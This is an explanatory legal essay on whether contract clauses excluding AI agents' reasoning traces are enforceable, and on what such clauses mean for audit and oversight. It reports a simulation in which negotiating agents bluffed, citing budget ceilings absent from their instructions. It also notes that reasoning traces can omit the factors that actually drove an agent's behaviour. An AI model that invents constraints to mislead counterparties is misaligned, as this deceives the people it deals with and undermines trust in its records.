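# Contract clauses that exclude AI agents' reasoning records: enforceability and effects on oversight

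## What is an agent's reasoning record, and when does it matter in a contract dispute?

An AI agent is a software system that acts on behalf of a person or company, such as by negotiating a price or placing an order. When two agents make a deal, each can leave a reasoning record, which may include the text its language model produced on the way to each offer. In a later dispute between the parties, a lawyer might want to use that record to argue about what the contract means. In June 2026 the contracts scholar David Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, published a sample exclusion clause, a contract term that would make such records irrelevant and inadmissible for that purpose. No court is known to have ruled on such a clause and no contract is known to contain one, so any view of its effect rests on older law, analogy and prediction.

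Judges would have to decide whether to enforce the clause. It also matters to auditors, regulators and the companies themselves, because they use the same records to find out what an agent did and why. If the records lose their value in court, companies may keep them less carefully.

### What an agent leaves behind

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use "agent" for software that takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about it and acts by itself to do what a user has asked. In one of their examples, a traveller types a request for a two-week trip to Bora Bora and within an hour has a fully booked and paid-for itinerary. In another, a business owner lets the software handle sales, and it sells the product for half its value. The person or company that puts an agent to work is its deployer, and normally bears the consequences of what the agent does.

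A purchase of this sort generates several kinds of text. The deployer writes the agent's instructions, called a prompt, and sets limits such as a maximum spend. The agent then runs in a loop. Its language model produces reasoning and then an action, which may be a message to the other side or a tool call (a structured request to another program, such as a stock database or a payment service). The software feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the agent accepts terms or stops. The text the model writes while working towards an answer is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. The deployer can store all, some or none of the text from the purchase.

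An experiment in *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests what such a file might contain. Gervais and Nay ran a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence. They told one agent to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and secure access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a playbook. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted exchanges, and the agents produced contract terms that were in neither prompt. They also bluffed, opening with high prices and citing budget ceilings and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions. Gervais and Nay did not quantify the bluffing, and a simulation differs from a live market. Still, a litigant facing such a deal would want more than the signed terms. The prompt would show that the buyer had set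 no ceiling and the messages would show that its agent claimed one, but only the trace could contain an explanation of where the figure came from.

Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of record that people often conflate when they discuss an agent's log. A provenance record is a timestamped, signed account of what the deployer told the agent and authorised it to do, which tools the agent called, and what it committed to. Infrastructure providers have spent the past year building ways to secure this information, and Hoffman thinks the problem is well on the way to being solved. A "fidelity record" would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did, and Hoffman doubts that one exists for most current models. A company can perfectly preserve a reasoning trace that is not faithful, meaning that it does not report the factors that actually produced the behaviour. Experiments have found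 models leaving such factors out.

The broader term, reasoning record, covers any stored account of why an agent acted, including explanations that someone requests afterwards. A purchasing manager asked to explain a deal months later can try to remember it, but a language model composes a new answer, and may compose a different one the next day. Giving the model the old log first would help only partly, since the model would then be interpreting the log much as an outside reader would.

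### How a record gets into a lawsuit

Many commercial contracts contain an integration clause, also called a merger clause, which states that the written contract is the parties' whole agreement. The clause is meant to stop either side from later claiming that an email or conversation was part of the deal. When agents negotiate, it may be unclear which document the clause protects. Hoffman's May 2026 post *Agentic...Zombies?* describes a dispute in which the parties find the seller's published terms, the modifications that two agents negotiated, the agents' logs and the platform's configuration, but have no standard way to tell which of these is the agreement.

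The parol evidence rule works alongside the integration clause. If the parties meant a document to be the final and complete statement of their deal, a court will not let earlier or simultaneous understandings contradict or add to it. But courts commonly look at outside evidence to resolve an ambiguity or to decide whether there was fraud or mistake.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. It is broad in American courts, and a party may have to hand over material that the judge will later refuse to consider. The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it. Admissibility is separate from weight, which is how much the evidence counts, so a court could admit a reasoning trace and believe very little of it.

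### Outward conduct and the electronic agent

Whether an agent's reasoning record matters in a contract dispute depends on whether a party's reasons matter in contract law, and the usual first answer is that they do not. American law students learn this from *Lucy v. Zehmer*, decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia in 1954. In December 1952, after several drinks, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he and his wife would sell W. O. Lucy a farm for $50,000, and both Zehmers signed. Zehmer later testified that he was bluffing to make Lucy admit he did not have the money, and that he had whispered this to his wife. The court ordered the sale to go ahead because it looked to what Zehmer's words and acts would reasonably convey, and held that a contract does not require "mental assent". Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract.

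The opinion gives some weight to what the parties actually think. The judges found that Lucy believed the deal was real, since he arranged the next day for his brother to put up half the money and then hired an attorney to examine the title. They also made an exception for cases where one party knows that the other attaches an unusual meaning to the words. Hoffman reads the case as requiring both that a reasonable person would see a contract and that the party suing did see one. That goes a little further than the opinion, which did not expressly make Lucy's belief a condition. But the exception has much the same effect, because a buyer who knew that the offer was a joke could not have enforced it.

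Legislatures have extended this outward-looking approach to machines. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* follows this wording and goes on to cover a person who deals with an electronic agent and has reason to know that a given step will complete the transaction. The uniform act's official comment says that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, so in effect the deployer makes whatever deal its agent makes. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts that electronic agents form.

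Deployers have had little success denying responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot had promised, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Scholars disagree about which legal theory best explains such results. Gervais and Nay rely on agency law, the rules under which one person can act for another. Desai and Riedl object that those rules suit people and that an AI agent is fundamentally software, so they prefer to use agency law to identify harms that engineers should design against. A deployer in a state with section 14 has a contract under either theory.

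Section 14 leaves the contract's terms and their meaning to ordinary contract law, where states of mind become relevant again.

### Where a state of mind still counts

Ambiguity is the plainest case in which a reasoning record can matter. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English decision of 1864, a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name were making the voyage, one leaving in October and the other in December. The buyer meant the first and the seller the second. The contract's wording favoured neither, and the buyer did not have to take the cotton. When the wording supports two readings equally, courts sometimes try to learn what the parties understood, and lawyers question the person who drafted the phrase. If that fails, judges use tie-breakers, such as reading the words against the party that wrote them. As a last resort, they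 find that there was no contract.

Hoffman suspects that agents could make disputes like *Raffles* common, though teachers usually present the case as a freak. People who trade with each other build up habits and shared usage, from which a judge can infer which ship named Peerless they probably meant. Two agents closing a single deal overnight, on an instruction such as "buy at reasonable terms", may have no such background.

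Other doctrines depend on honesty or knowledge. Good faith in performing a contract includes honesty in fact. Some rules about wilful breach depend on why the party broke its promise. A claim of fraud requires scienter, meaning that someone knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The invented budget ceilings in Gervais and Nay's experiment show how easily a false statement could arise without a person composing it.

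In disputes about authority, by contrast, the best evidence is usually the provenance record. If a deployer capped spending at $10,000 and the agent spent $50,000, the instructions are enough to show that the agent exceeded its limit, and nobody needs its reasons. The deployer may still have to pay under the doctrine of apparent authority, if its own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent could make the deal. The deployer can also ratify an unauthorised deal by knowingly keeping the benefits. Hoffman imagines a procurement agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, through a configuration error, accepts a clause obliging its deployer to indemnify suppliers. On Monday the staff take in the goods and pay the invoices. Whether the company has accepted the clause depends on what its people knew or deliberately avoided learning. The trace matters in such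 a case mainly because the staff could have read it.

### Mistake, and the programmer's knowledge

Mistake is the only one of these doctrines that judges have already applied to contracts between programs. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the appellant, Quoine, ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and the number of orders on Quoine's exchange fell. The platform's software then flagged two customers, who were trading with borrowed ether, as accounts that might be unable to repay, and began buying ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, whose automated trading software was asking about 10 bitcoin per ether when the market rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092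 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party whose error the other side knew about. No human on either side knew of the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered, and at what time. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked at the knowledge of its programmer, a B2C2 director named Maxime Boonen. They asked whether, when he wrote in the 10-bitcoin price, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. Anything he learned later, up to the moment of contract, would also count. Boonen said the software needed some price to work from when there were too few orders on the exchange, and that a price so far from the market would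 protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The trial judge believed him, and the majority saw no reason to disagree. They also held that the customers' error was about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the contract, and B2C2 won on the contract claim.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader, knowing the circumstances, would have thought of the trades. He found his answer in an email B2C2 sent the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

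The case was manageable because the programmer could be questioned and his code would do only what he had written. At the trial stage the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared such programs to a kitchen blender and expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The blender comparison fits a language-model agent badly. The same prompt can lead to different offers on different runs, and no programmer chose the price. The deployer wrote a general instruction, and the company that trained the model did not know about the deal. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose mental state is relevant when no human takes part in forming the contract. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* likewise expresses doubt that the programmer test suits decisions made by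 machine learning. It also quotes a UK Supreme Court judge who, in a 2018 patent case, was confident that courts would be able to identify the governing mind of robots as they do for corporations, though no UK court had yet had to do so.

A court with such a case could examine what the deployer knew when it wrote the instructions and while the agent was running. The provenance record would help. The trace might too, because a deployer that watched its agent's reasoning live, saw that the other side had misread a price and let the deal close would have the kind of knowledge the Singapore majority described. A court might instead use the trace in place of testimony like Boonen's, but that is reasonable only if the trace is faithful. A court applying Mance's test would need no reasoning record. If other courts adopted that test, a party that agreed to exclude the trace would lose little in a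 mistake case. However, Singapore judgments do not bind courts elsewhere, and this one was about deterministic software.

### Three views of what an agent's reasons are worth

Gervais and Nay think that the law can mostly do without the agent's reasons. They argue that legal intent is better understood as a tool for deciding when legal consequences attach, and was never a report on anyone's inner state. A contract requires an outward sign of agreement that a court can attribute to someone able to bear responsibility, and the deployer gave that sign by choosing to use the system. Unpredictability does not change this, since human agents surprise their employers too, and a deployer is often better placed than its counterparty to know what its system might do. The argument is strong on whom a deal binds but, as Hoffman points out, it leaves open what the deployer has agreed to, and the objective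 theory of contract cannot fully answer that question when the words truly support two readings.

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, argues by contrast that the objective theory is a rule of evidence. On this view, courts care about real agreement, but they disregard a story like Zehmer's because they cannot trust a party's account of its own intentions once it wants to escape the deal. Toomey imagines one language model writing that it can supply 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. A bystander would see a contract, but Toomey thinks it absurd for the state to enforce one if no person's intentions lie behind it. The models may not have meant anything by the words, any more than clouds that happened to form a sentence would, and the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respect for people's choices and protection of those who rely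 on promises, all concern people's minds. Cohen, in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, counts this evidentiary version as one of four objective theories that contract law uses, which may explain why both camps can find cases to cite.

Hoffman largely accepts Toomey's theory but rejects the example. The disputes that reach courts will involve companies that deliberately deployed agents and suppliers that relied on the result when they shipped goods. If a company could escape a contract by blaming its agent, it would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more. Section 14 is also hard to reconcile with refusing to enforce agents' contracts.

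If Toomey is right that courts look for people's real intentions, the deployer's instructions are good evidence. The model's trace is only indirect evidence, because on this account the model had no intention for the trace to record. An explanation that the deployer obtains from its agent after the dispute begins would be the weakest evidence because, like Zehmer's testimony, it was produced after the event by a party with money at stake.

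Hoffman's position lies between the other two. Some contract disputes do depend on reasons, though perhaps very few, and in those disputes an agent's trace may not provide reliable evidence. Testimony and admissions rest on a fixed past fact, something the witness saw or the party said, and Hoffman doubts that a trace gives access to any such fact. One alternative is to interpret the contract without looking for a mind behind it. Hoffman borrows an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that a judge builds the best reading of a text from its structure, its purpose and the practices around it. But this method needs surrounding material, and a first deal between two agents may have little.

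The contract itself may contain more evidence of what the parties intended than lawyers have assumed. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and law students and lawyers did slightly better. The researchers also gave language models the same task. A judge with such a method could fill a gap in a contract without asking anyone for reasons. But filling a gap is easier than deciding which of two ships called Peerless the parties meant, and a contract that two agents produced overnight from a loose instruction may hold fewer clues than the contracts in the experiment.

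## What would an exclusion clause say and do?

Hoffman put the sample clause in a footnote and introduced it with the words "Maybe something like". It illustrates a passing suggestion that companies might write "a merger clause for agentic agents", and a company's lawyers would probably tighten it before using it. It has six parts:

- Part (a) makes the agreement, the signed order and any schedules the complete statement of the deal. They replace all earlier understandings and negotiations, including those between the parties' agents.
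- Part (b) provides that prompts, configurations, logs, reasoning traces and similar material are not terms of the contract.
- In part (c), both parties state that they have not depended on explanations of why either side's agent proposed or accepted a term, and that they will not do so in future. This covers explanations that someone requests later. The parties agree that such an account may not reflect the real basis for the agent's conduct, and they waive any claim "premised on the content of such an account".
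- Part (d) makes the signed order conclusive evidence of the terms. As far as the law allows, the parties give up the right to demand or introduce prompts, configurations, traces, model internals and "deliberative logs" in order to vary, supplement or interpret the contract. They also agree that none of this is admissible to prove what a term means.
- Part (e) lifts (c) and (d) for five purposes: (i) proving fraud, intentional misrepresentation or the deliberate production or concealment of a record; (ii) authenticating the order; (iii) settling a dispute about an agent's authority; (iv) deciding whether the contract is void or voidable on grounds that the parties cannot waive; and (v) obeying a discovery obligation or order that a court declines to limit.
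- Part (f) is a fallback. If a court refuses to enforce any of (d), the first three parts survive, and the parties still intend the material to carry no weight in interpretation.

These parts use four legal devices. Parts (a) and (b) define the contract's terms, much as an ordinary integration clause does. They alone would not keep a trace out of court, because a document that is not part of a contract can still be evidence of what the contract means. Part (c) disclaims reliance, which makes it harder for a party to claim that an agent's account misled it. Part (d) waives discovery, so neither side can demand the other's files, and restricts evidence, so neither side can use the files it already has. The restriction matters even without discovery, since each company may hold its own agent's trace and want to show it to the judge.

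Courts apply different rules to each device, so one could fail while the others stand. Part (f) provides for this by addressing how much weight a trace should get if a court admits it. A judge who insists on seeing the trace could still honour the parties' wish by ignoring it when deciding what a term means.

The clause excludes more than its rationale supports. Part (c) rests on the idea that an agent's account of its reasons may be wrong, which is a fair worry about traces. But part (d) also covers prompts and configurations. These are the deployer's own instructions, and they belong to the provenance record, which Hoffman considers nearly a solved problem.

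### Reception and nearest relatives

Nobody appears to have adopted the clause or published a detailed criticism of it. A commenter on Hoffman's post said that such boilerplate was the most likely outcome and would make chain-of-thought evidence inadmissible in most cases. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* does not mention the clause, but predicts that companies will respond to consumers who use AI by adding more procedural hurdles to their contracts, such as strict notice periods and documentation requirements.

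The most similar proposal is in Mayer Brown's *M&A Discovery in the AI Era* (2026), which suggests that the buyer of a company promise not to seek, subpoena or introduce the prompts, outputs and chat logs that deal teams generate with AI tools. The firm's stated reason is that sellers do not want their prompts about what they had to disclose to become evidence of scienter. The proposal covers people who use AI while they negotiate, and it binds only the buyer. It also relies on legal privilege by having the parties presume that the material was created for communication with lawyers. Hoffman's clause binds both sides, makes no such presumption, and has an exception for fraud, which the law firm's short outline lacks. Mayer Brown's proposal is evidence that practising lawyers see a use for this kind of promise.

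Contracts for AI agents seem to be moving the other way. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) reports a shift towards governance and audit rights in agreements between agent suppliers and their customers. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* lists eight recurring provisions that allocate most of the risk in agentic commerce. They include audit rights and ownership of agents' output data, but no exclusion of reasoning records. The two trends can coexist, since a company may want its vendor to give it full access to its own agent's logs and still prefer that its trading partners never see them.

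The companies would more likely put a term like this in a standing supply agreement or in published terms than leave their agents to draft it while closing a deal overnight. AAA-ICDR's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes another possible route, the Legal Context Protocol. This is an open standard for connecting legal terms to agents' transactions in a form that others can find and verify.

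### The signed order

The clause uses a placeholder, "[Order/Cart Mandate]", for the document that will be conclusive. "Cart Mandate" comes from the first version of the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. In AP2, a mandate is a digital record of what a user has authorised, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2, released at the same time, which lets an agent pay while its user is away.

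AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how such a purchase works. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent drafts an "open" mandate listing limits such as the permitted merchants, items and budget. The user reviews and signs it on a screen controlled by ordinary software, not a language model. The agent then assembles an order, and the merchant signs the details. Next, the agent signs a "closed" mandate containing a hash of those details, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the order. The merchant's software checks the hash and the user's limits before completing the sale. A separate payment mandate, tied to the same order, goes to the companies handling the payment. A user who is present approves the final order directly.

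In a dispute, an adjudicator can repeat these checks to establish what the user authorised and what each side saw. The results are good evidence of the terms but may leave their meaning open. For example, the sample order in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is for a pair of sneakers at $199, with "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns". A signature proves that the merchant offered standard shipping, but it doesn't establish the day the shoes should arrive. The mandate also has no field for the agent's reasoning.

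The first version's Intent Mandate, which a user signed before leaving the agent to buy alone, could include a "Prompt Playback", the agent's plain-language description of what it understood the user to want. If parties used that mandate as their signed order, Hoffman's clause would conflict with itself, because (a) and (d) would make the description part of the conclusive record, while under (b) an agent's output cannot be a term. A drafter using version 0.2 would avoid most of this problem by naming the closed Checkout Mandate, which has replaced the Cart Mandate.

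AP2 is also a payment system built mainly for shopping. Its first version listed real-time negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents only as a long-term aim, so a large industrial order may depend on another signed document. Payment companies are still investing in the same kind of record. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for merchants, banks and card networks to look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

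### An invented dispute about 10,000 sensors

Suppose that in August a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent agree on an order of 10,000 sensors at $40 each. The signed order requires delivery "by the end of the quarter". The buyer's agent assumes in its trace that this means the calendar quarter, which ends on 30 September. The supplier's agent assumes in its trace that it means the supplier's fiscal quarter, which ends on 31 October. Neither agent tells the other what it assumed. The sensors arrive on 30 October, and the delay costs the buyer $60,000 in idle production.

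Without an exclusion clause, the judge would start with the contract's wording. To an outsider, "the quarter" most naturally means the calendar quarter, and the judge might award the buyer $60,000 on that basis alone. If the judge found the phrase ambiguous, each side could demand the other's trace and offer its own. The traces would show only that the agents had made different assumptions, which was already obvious from the dispute. American courts usually deal with such a misunderstanding by asking whether one party knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant. The buyer should win under that test, because the supplier had reason to know that its fiscal calendar was unusual and the buyer had no reason to know of it.

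If a judge thought both readings equally reasonable, the dispute would be similar to the case of the two ships named Peerless. But a missing delivery date does not normally undo a sale, because American sales law supplies a reasonable time for delivery. The buyer would then have to show that 30 October was unreasonably late.

With the clause, neither side could use the traces or the prompts to prove what "quarter" meant. The judge would still have the signed order, any trade customs and probably the agents' messages to each other. Part (a) prevents those messages from being terms, but part (d) does not list them as excluded material. If the messages showed that the supplier's agent had proposed the phrase, the rule that resolves doubt against the drafter would also favour the buyer. The buyer should again recover $60,000. The clause would have worked well, because it removed evidence that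 could not settle the question and saved both companies from paying lawyers and experts to argue about the traces.

The result would reverse if the buyer's agent had found the fiscal calendar on the supplier's website during the negotiation, noted in its trace that the supplier probably meant 31 October, and accepted the phrase without comment. Without the clause, the supplier would then have the better case, provided that it did not know the buyer meant September. A party that actually knows what the other side means generally cannot hold it to a different meaning. With the clause, the supplier could not use the trace to show what the buyer's agent understood, and the buyer could collect $60,000 for the missed September deadline.

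The supplier could respond that a bare record of the website visit is not a "deliberative log", so (d) does not cover it. The buyer would point to (f), which gives no weight to the artifacts "described above", a phrase that seems to include the ordinary logs listed in (b). Even if the judge considered the record, it would show only that the buyer's agent had access to the calendar. The trace is stronger evidence because it contains the inference about what the supplier meant.

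The trace need not be faithful to be useful here, because the supplier wants to prove only that the agent had worked out the other side's meaning, not that this thought caused the agent to accept. The warning in (c) that an account may not reflect the agent's actual reasons therefore doesn't address what the supplier is trying to prove. The supplier would still have to persuade the court that its opponent knew what its software had written. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, asks whether the law should treat a principal as knowing everything inside the model its agent runs on. It is easier to argue that a principal knew what its agent wrote about this very deal than that it knew something from the model's training, but courts have not settled that either.

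### Mistake, good faith and fraud

The supplier could not use the trace to interpret the contract, so it might plead mistake instead, as Quoine did in Singapore. It would argue that it misunderstood the delivery date and that the buyer's agent knew. Part (d) would not stop this plea, because the supplier would be offering the trace to escape the obligation, not to interpret it. Part (c) might stop it, because if the supplier's case depends on what the buyer's agent wrote, the buyer can argue that it is a claim "premised on the content of such an account", which both sides have waived.

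The supplier can reply that it is defending against a $60,000 claim, and that (c) waives claims without mentioning defences. It can also argue that its case is premised on the mistake and that the trace is only proof of it. Both replies are plausible, but neither is certain to succeed. The exception in (e)(iv) is unlikely to help, because it covers only grounds that the parties cannot waive, such as illegality, incapacity and unconscionability. The law generally lets parties decide in advance who bears the risk of a mistake. A drafter who wanted to exclude traces only from arguments about meaning would need to narrow (c) to match (d).

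A claim about good faith fares better. Suppose the supplier's agent had the sensors ready in September but held them back to extract a higher price on the next order. The buyer could offer the agent's trace to show why it delayed. Clause (d) does not exclude the trace, because the buyer is not using it to interpret a term. Clause (c) does not seem to exclude it either, since it covers accounts of why an agent "reached, proposed, or accepted any term" but not accounts of how it later behaved. However, (c) does exclude a trace from the negotiation itself, such as one suggesting that the supplier never meant to deliver on time. Clause (e)(iv) would not allow that trace, because it concerns claims that the contract is invalid and the buyer is suing on a valid one. If the buyer alleged fraud, it could turn to (e)(i).

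The fraud exception has a different gap. It lifts (c) and (d) for material offered to "prove" fraud but doesn't mention material offered to disprove it. A seller might lose money because the buyer's agent cited a non-existent budget ceiling, as agents did in Gervais and Nay's simulation. The seller could use the buyer's prompt to show that the buyer had set no ceiling. The buyer might answer with its agent's trace, which shows that the agent mistook a figure in an old purchase order for a budget ceiling.

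The buyer can probably get the trace admitted anyway, because (d) bars this material only when a party uses it to vary, supplement or interpret the contract. But the buyer would be at a disadvantage, since the exception exempts the seller's evidence from (c), while the buyer's remains subject to the parties' agreement there that an agent's account may not reflect the real basis for its conduct. A judge would probably see that this is unfair and discount the difference. Changing "prove" to "prove or disprove" would remove the argument.

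The authority exception uses words that may not fit AI agents. It applies when the parties dispute whether an agent acted within the authority "its principal conferred". Mik, reviewing an article by the agency-law scholar Deborah DeMott, reports DeMott's view that agentic AI is a tool that its user deploys and not the user's agent in the legal sense. If a court agreed, there would be no principal and, strictly speaking, no authority to dispute. The court would probably still read the exception as referring to the limits a deployer had set, but the clause could refer to those limits directly. The exception also lets a company introduce its own prompts by claiming that its agent had no authority to accept delivery in October. The judge could then consider the prompts when deciding whether the agent had authority but, under (d), not when deciding what "quarter" meant.

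### No duty to keep a record

All five exceptions are useful only if there is a reasoning record to produce. The clause does not require either company to make its agent write out its reasoning, or to store that text for any length of time. AP2 does not supply these requirements, because its specification leaves retention and retrieval outside its scope.

Some advice to companies favours early deletion. *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends keeping records of an agent's actions for a year or more but deleting its free-text reasoning within weeks, unless someone needs a particular trace for a live incident. Exception (e)(i) lets a party prove that its opponent deliberately concealed a record, but a company that routinely deletes every trace after a month would say it had concealed nothing. On that schedule,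 both agents' August traces would be gone before the sensors arrived on 30 October.

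## When do courts enforce a promise not to rely on outside statements?

In part (c) of the sample clause, each side states that it has not relied on any account of an agent's reasons. This resembles the non-reliance (or anti-reliance) clauses that lawyers have long written into contracts for the sale of companies. A buyer who signs one promises that it did not base its decision on anything the seller said outside the contract.

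The promise is powerful because of how the law defines fraud. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court lists five elements that a plaintiff must prove:

- The defendant made a false representation, usually of fact.
- It knew or believed that the representation was false, or was recklessly indifferent to the truth.
- It intended to make the plaintiff act or refrain from acting.
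- The plaintiff did so in justifiable reliance on the representation.
- The plaintiff suffered damage as a result.

A non-reliance clause removes the reliance element of a misrepresentation claim. A buyer that has declared in writing that it relied on nothing outside the contract cannot base such a claim on a sales presentation, however false it was.

If reliance is missing, a judge can dismiss the complaint without deciding whether the seller lied, and often before either side has handed over its internal files. An enforceable non-reliance clause could therefore keep a company's agent traces out of view more completely than a rule about evidence, because once the judge dismisses the claim, nobody has a reason to demand the traces.

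### What Delaware courts look for

Delaware has an unusually developed body of law on these clauses, since many American companies incorporate there and many acquisition agreements adopt its law.

An integration clause alone does not defeat a fraud claim, because a buyer can accept that the written contract is the whole deal and still claim that a lie persuaded it to sign. Delaware judges require a clear promise not to rely on outside statements, and they will not infer one from what an often-quoted 2006 opinion called "murky integration clauses". Part (a) of the sample clause would therefore be no defence to fraud, since it doesn't say that nobody relied on what the agents told each other.

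The promise must also come from the party that claims it was deceived. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for business disputes, called this point "critical" in *FdG Logistics v. A&R Logistics* (2016). The Delaware Supreme Court (2016) affirmed the decision seven months later in a short order that adopted the lower court's reasons. A seller's statement that it makes no other representations is not a promise by the buyer that it relied on no others. Companies that deploy AI sales agents could easily get this wrong by issuing a notice that the agent's messages are not representations. That notice comes from the company accused of lying, so a Delaware court would probably not let it defeat a fraud claim.

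Delaware courts do not require a promise not to rely on outside statements to use particular words. *Prairie Capital III v. Double E Holding* (2015) concerned an investment firm that bought a manufacturer for $27 million. The firm alleged that managers had been about $650,000 short of a $3.2 million sales target and had faked shipments to close the gap. The contract said that the buyer had relied on its own investigation and on the representations in the contract, but it did not expressly say that the buyer had not relied on outside statements. The judge held that this list, read together with the integration clause, meant that the buyer had relied on nothing else. The judge also applied this limit to omissions, because a plaintiff can redescribe almost any lie as a failure to mention the truth. Davis Polk's *Will Anti-Reliance Provisions Preclude Extra-Contractual Fraud Claims* described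 the ruling as showing that Delaware requires no "magic words", and noted that the law varies between jurisdictions.

The promise can come before the sale contract. In *RAA Management v. Savage Sports* (2012), a prospective bidder had signed a confidentiality agreement to see a company's files. Under it, only representations in a final sale contract would have legal effect. No sale followed, and the bidder sued to recover what it had spent on investigating the company. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, even though the bidder alleged deliberate lies. A platform on which agents trade could similarly require every company to make the promise when it registers, before any agent sends a message.

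### The Feeney brothers' shares

Winston (2026), in *Feeney Brothers Excavation Trust v. Artera Services Holdco, LLC*, applied these tests to a very large loss. In late 2020 Brendan and Aidan Feeney invited bids for their utility construction business. One finalist offered cash. The other, Artera, offered a lower price, paid partly in its own equity. According to the Feeneys' complaint, two Artera executives told them in a presentation in about April 2021 that an independent consultant valued Artera's shares every quarter and that the current value was $160 each. The executives also predicted a stock market listing within a couple of years, when the price might double or triple, and put 2021 earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation at $430 million.

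The brothers chose Artera. Their family trust received 187,500 units, an indirect stake in Artera that the contract valued at $30 million. The 2021 earnings were $312 million. In May 2024 a partner at the private equity firm behind Artera said on a call that a consultant had valued the common stock at $0.08 a share. At that price the trust's stake would be worth $15,000.

The Feeneys alleged that Artera knew its statements were false and that no independent consultant had produced the $160 figure. Nobody has tested those allegations at trial. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Winston concluded on July 31, 2026 that it would not, and dismissed the whole case.

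The decisive term was section 3.10 of the agreement under which the trust received its units. There the trust "represents and warrants" that Artera had made it "no representation or warranty, express or implied, whether written or oral" about Artera's finances, prospects or value, except for those in section 2, which covered matters such as Artera's power to issue the units. The body of section 3.10 does not state that the trust "did not rely" on anything else. Winston found it sufficient that the trust itself had denied that any other representations existed, because a party cannot rely on a statement that it has agreed nobody made. The excluded subjects also matched those of the presentation.

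The $160 figure appeared in the contract's opening definitions, but this did not help the Feeneys. Winston read it as the value the parties would assign to the units when recording the exchange, not as an assurance of what the units were worth. A number in a signed document is therefore not necessarily a representation that can support a fraud claim, so a signed order may not preserve everything an agent said about price or quality.

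The Feeneys' best precedent was *Labyrinth v. Urich*, a 2024 decision in which the same court refused to enforce a very similar term. The buyer in that case had acknowledged that nobody had made representations outside the contract, but also stated that it "has conducted" its own investigation and that the seller had given it access to staff, records and other data for that investigation. The court thought this could mean that the buyer did rely on outside information. Section 3.10, by contrast, stated only that the trust had "the opportunity" to ask questions. The complaint did not allege that the Feeneys had asked any about Artera's business, whereas the *Labyrinth* buyer had alleged that it asked specific questions and that the seller obstructed them.

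The distinction is narrow because, as Winston acknowledged, the buyer in *Prairie Capital* had also declared that it had investigated independently, and the court enforced that clause. A drafter might try to strengthen part (c) by adding that each company had been able to inspect the other's agent logs, but this could weaken it by implying that the companies had used them. Agents may also give buyers an advantage that the Feeneys lacked, because a purchasing agent can ask a seller dozens of questions at almost no cost, and the message history will record each question and answer.

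Winston supported the result with an argument from *Abry Partners*, the 2006 decision behind much of this case law. Refusing to enforce the clause would punish the seller's lie but overlook the buyer's. The buyer had stated in writing that no outside representations existed, and it now wanted to prove that they did and that it had believed them. Delaware judges call this the "double liar" problem. The argument is strongest when the buyer has lawyers, understands the sentence it is signing and could have asked for a warranty instead. The Feeneys were selling a business with a base price of $700 million, and they could have demanded a warranty about the value of Artera's equity. The argument is less convincing when the buyer's lie is a standard sentence that the other side drafted and no person on the buyer's side read, which may often be the case when an agent accepts published terms.

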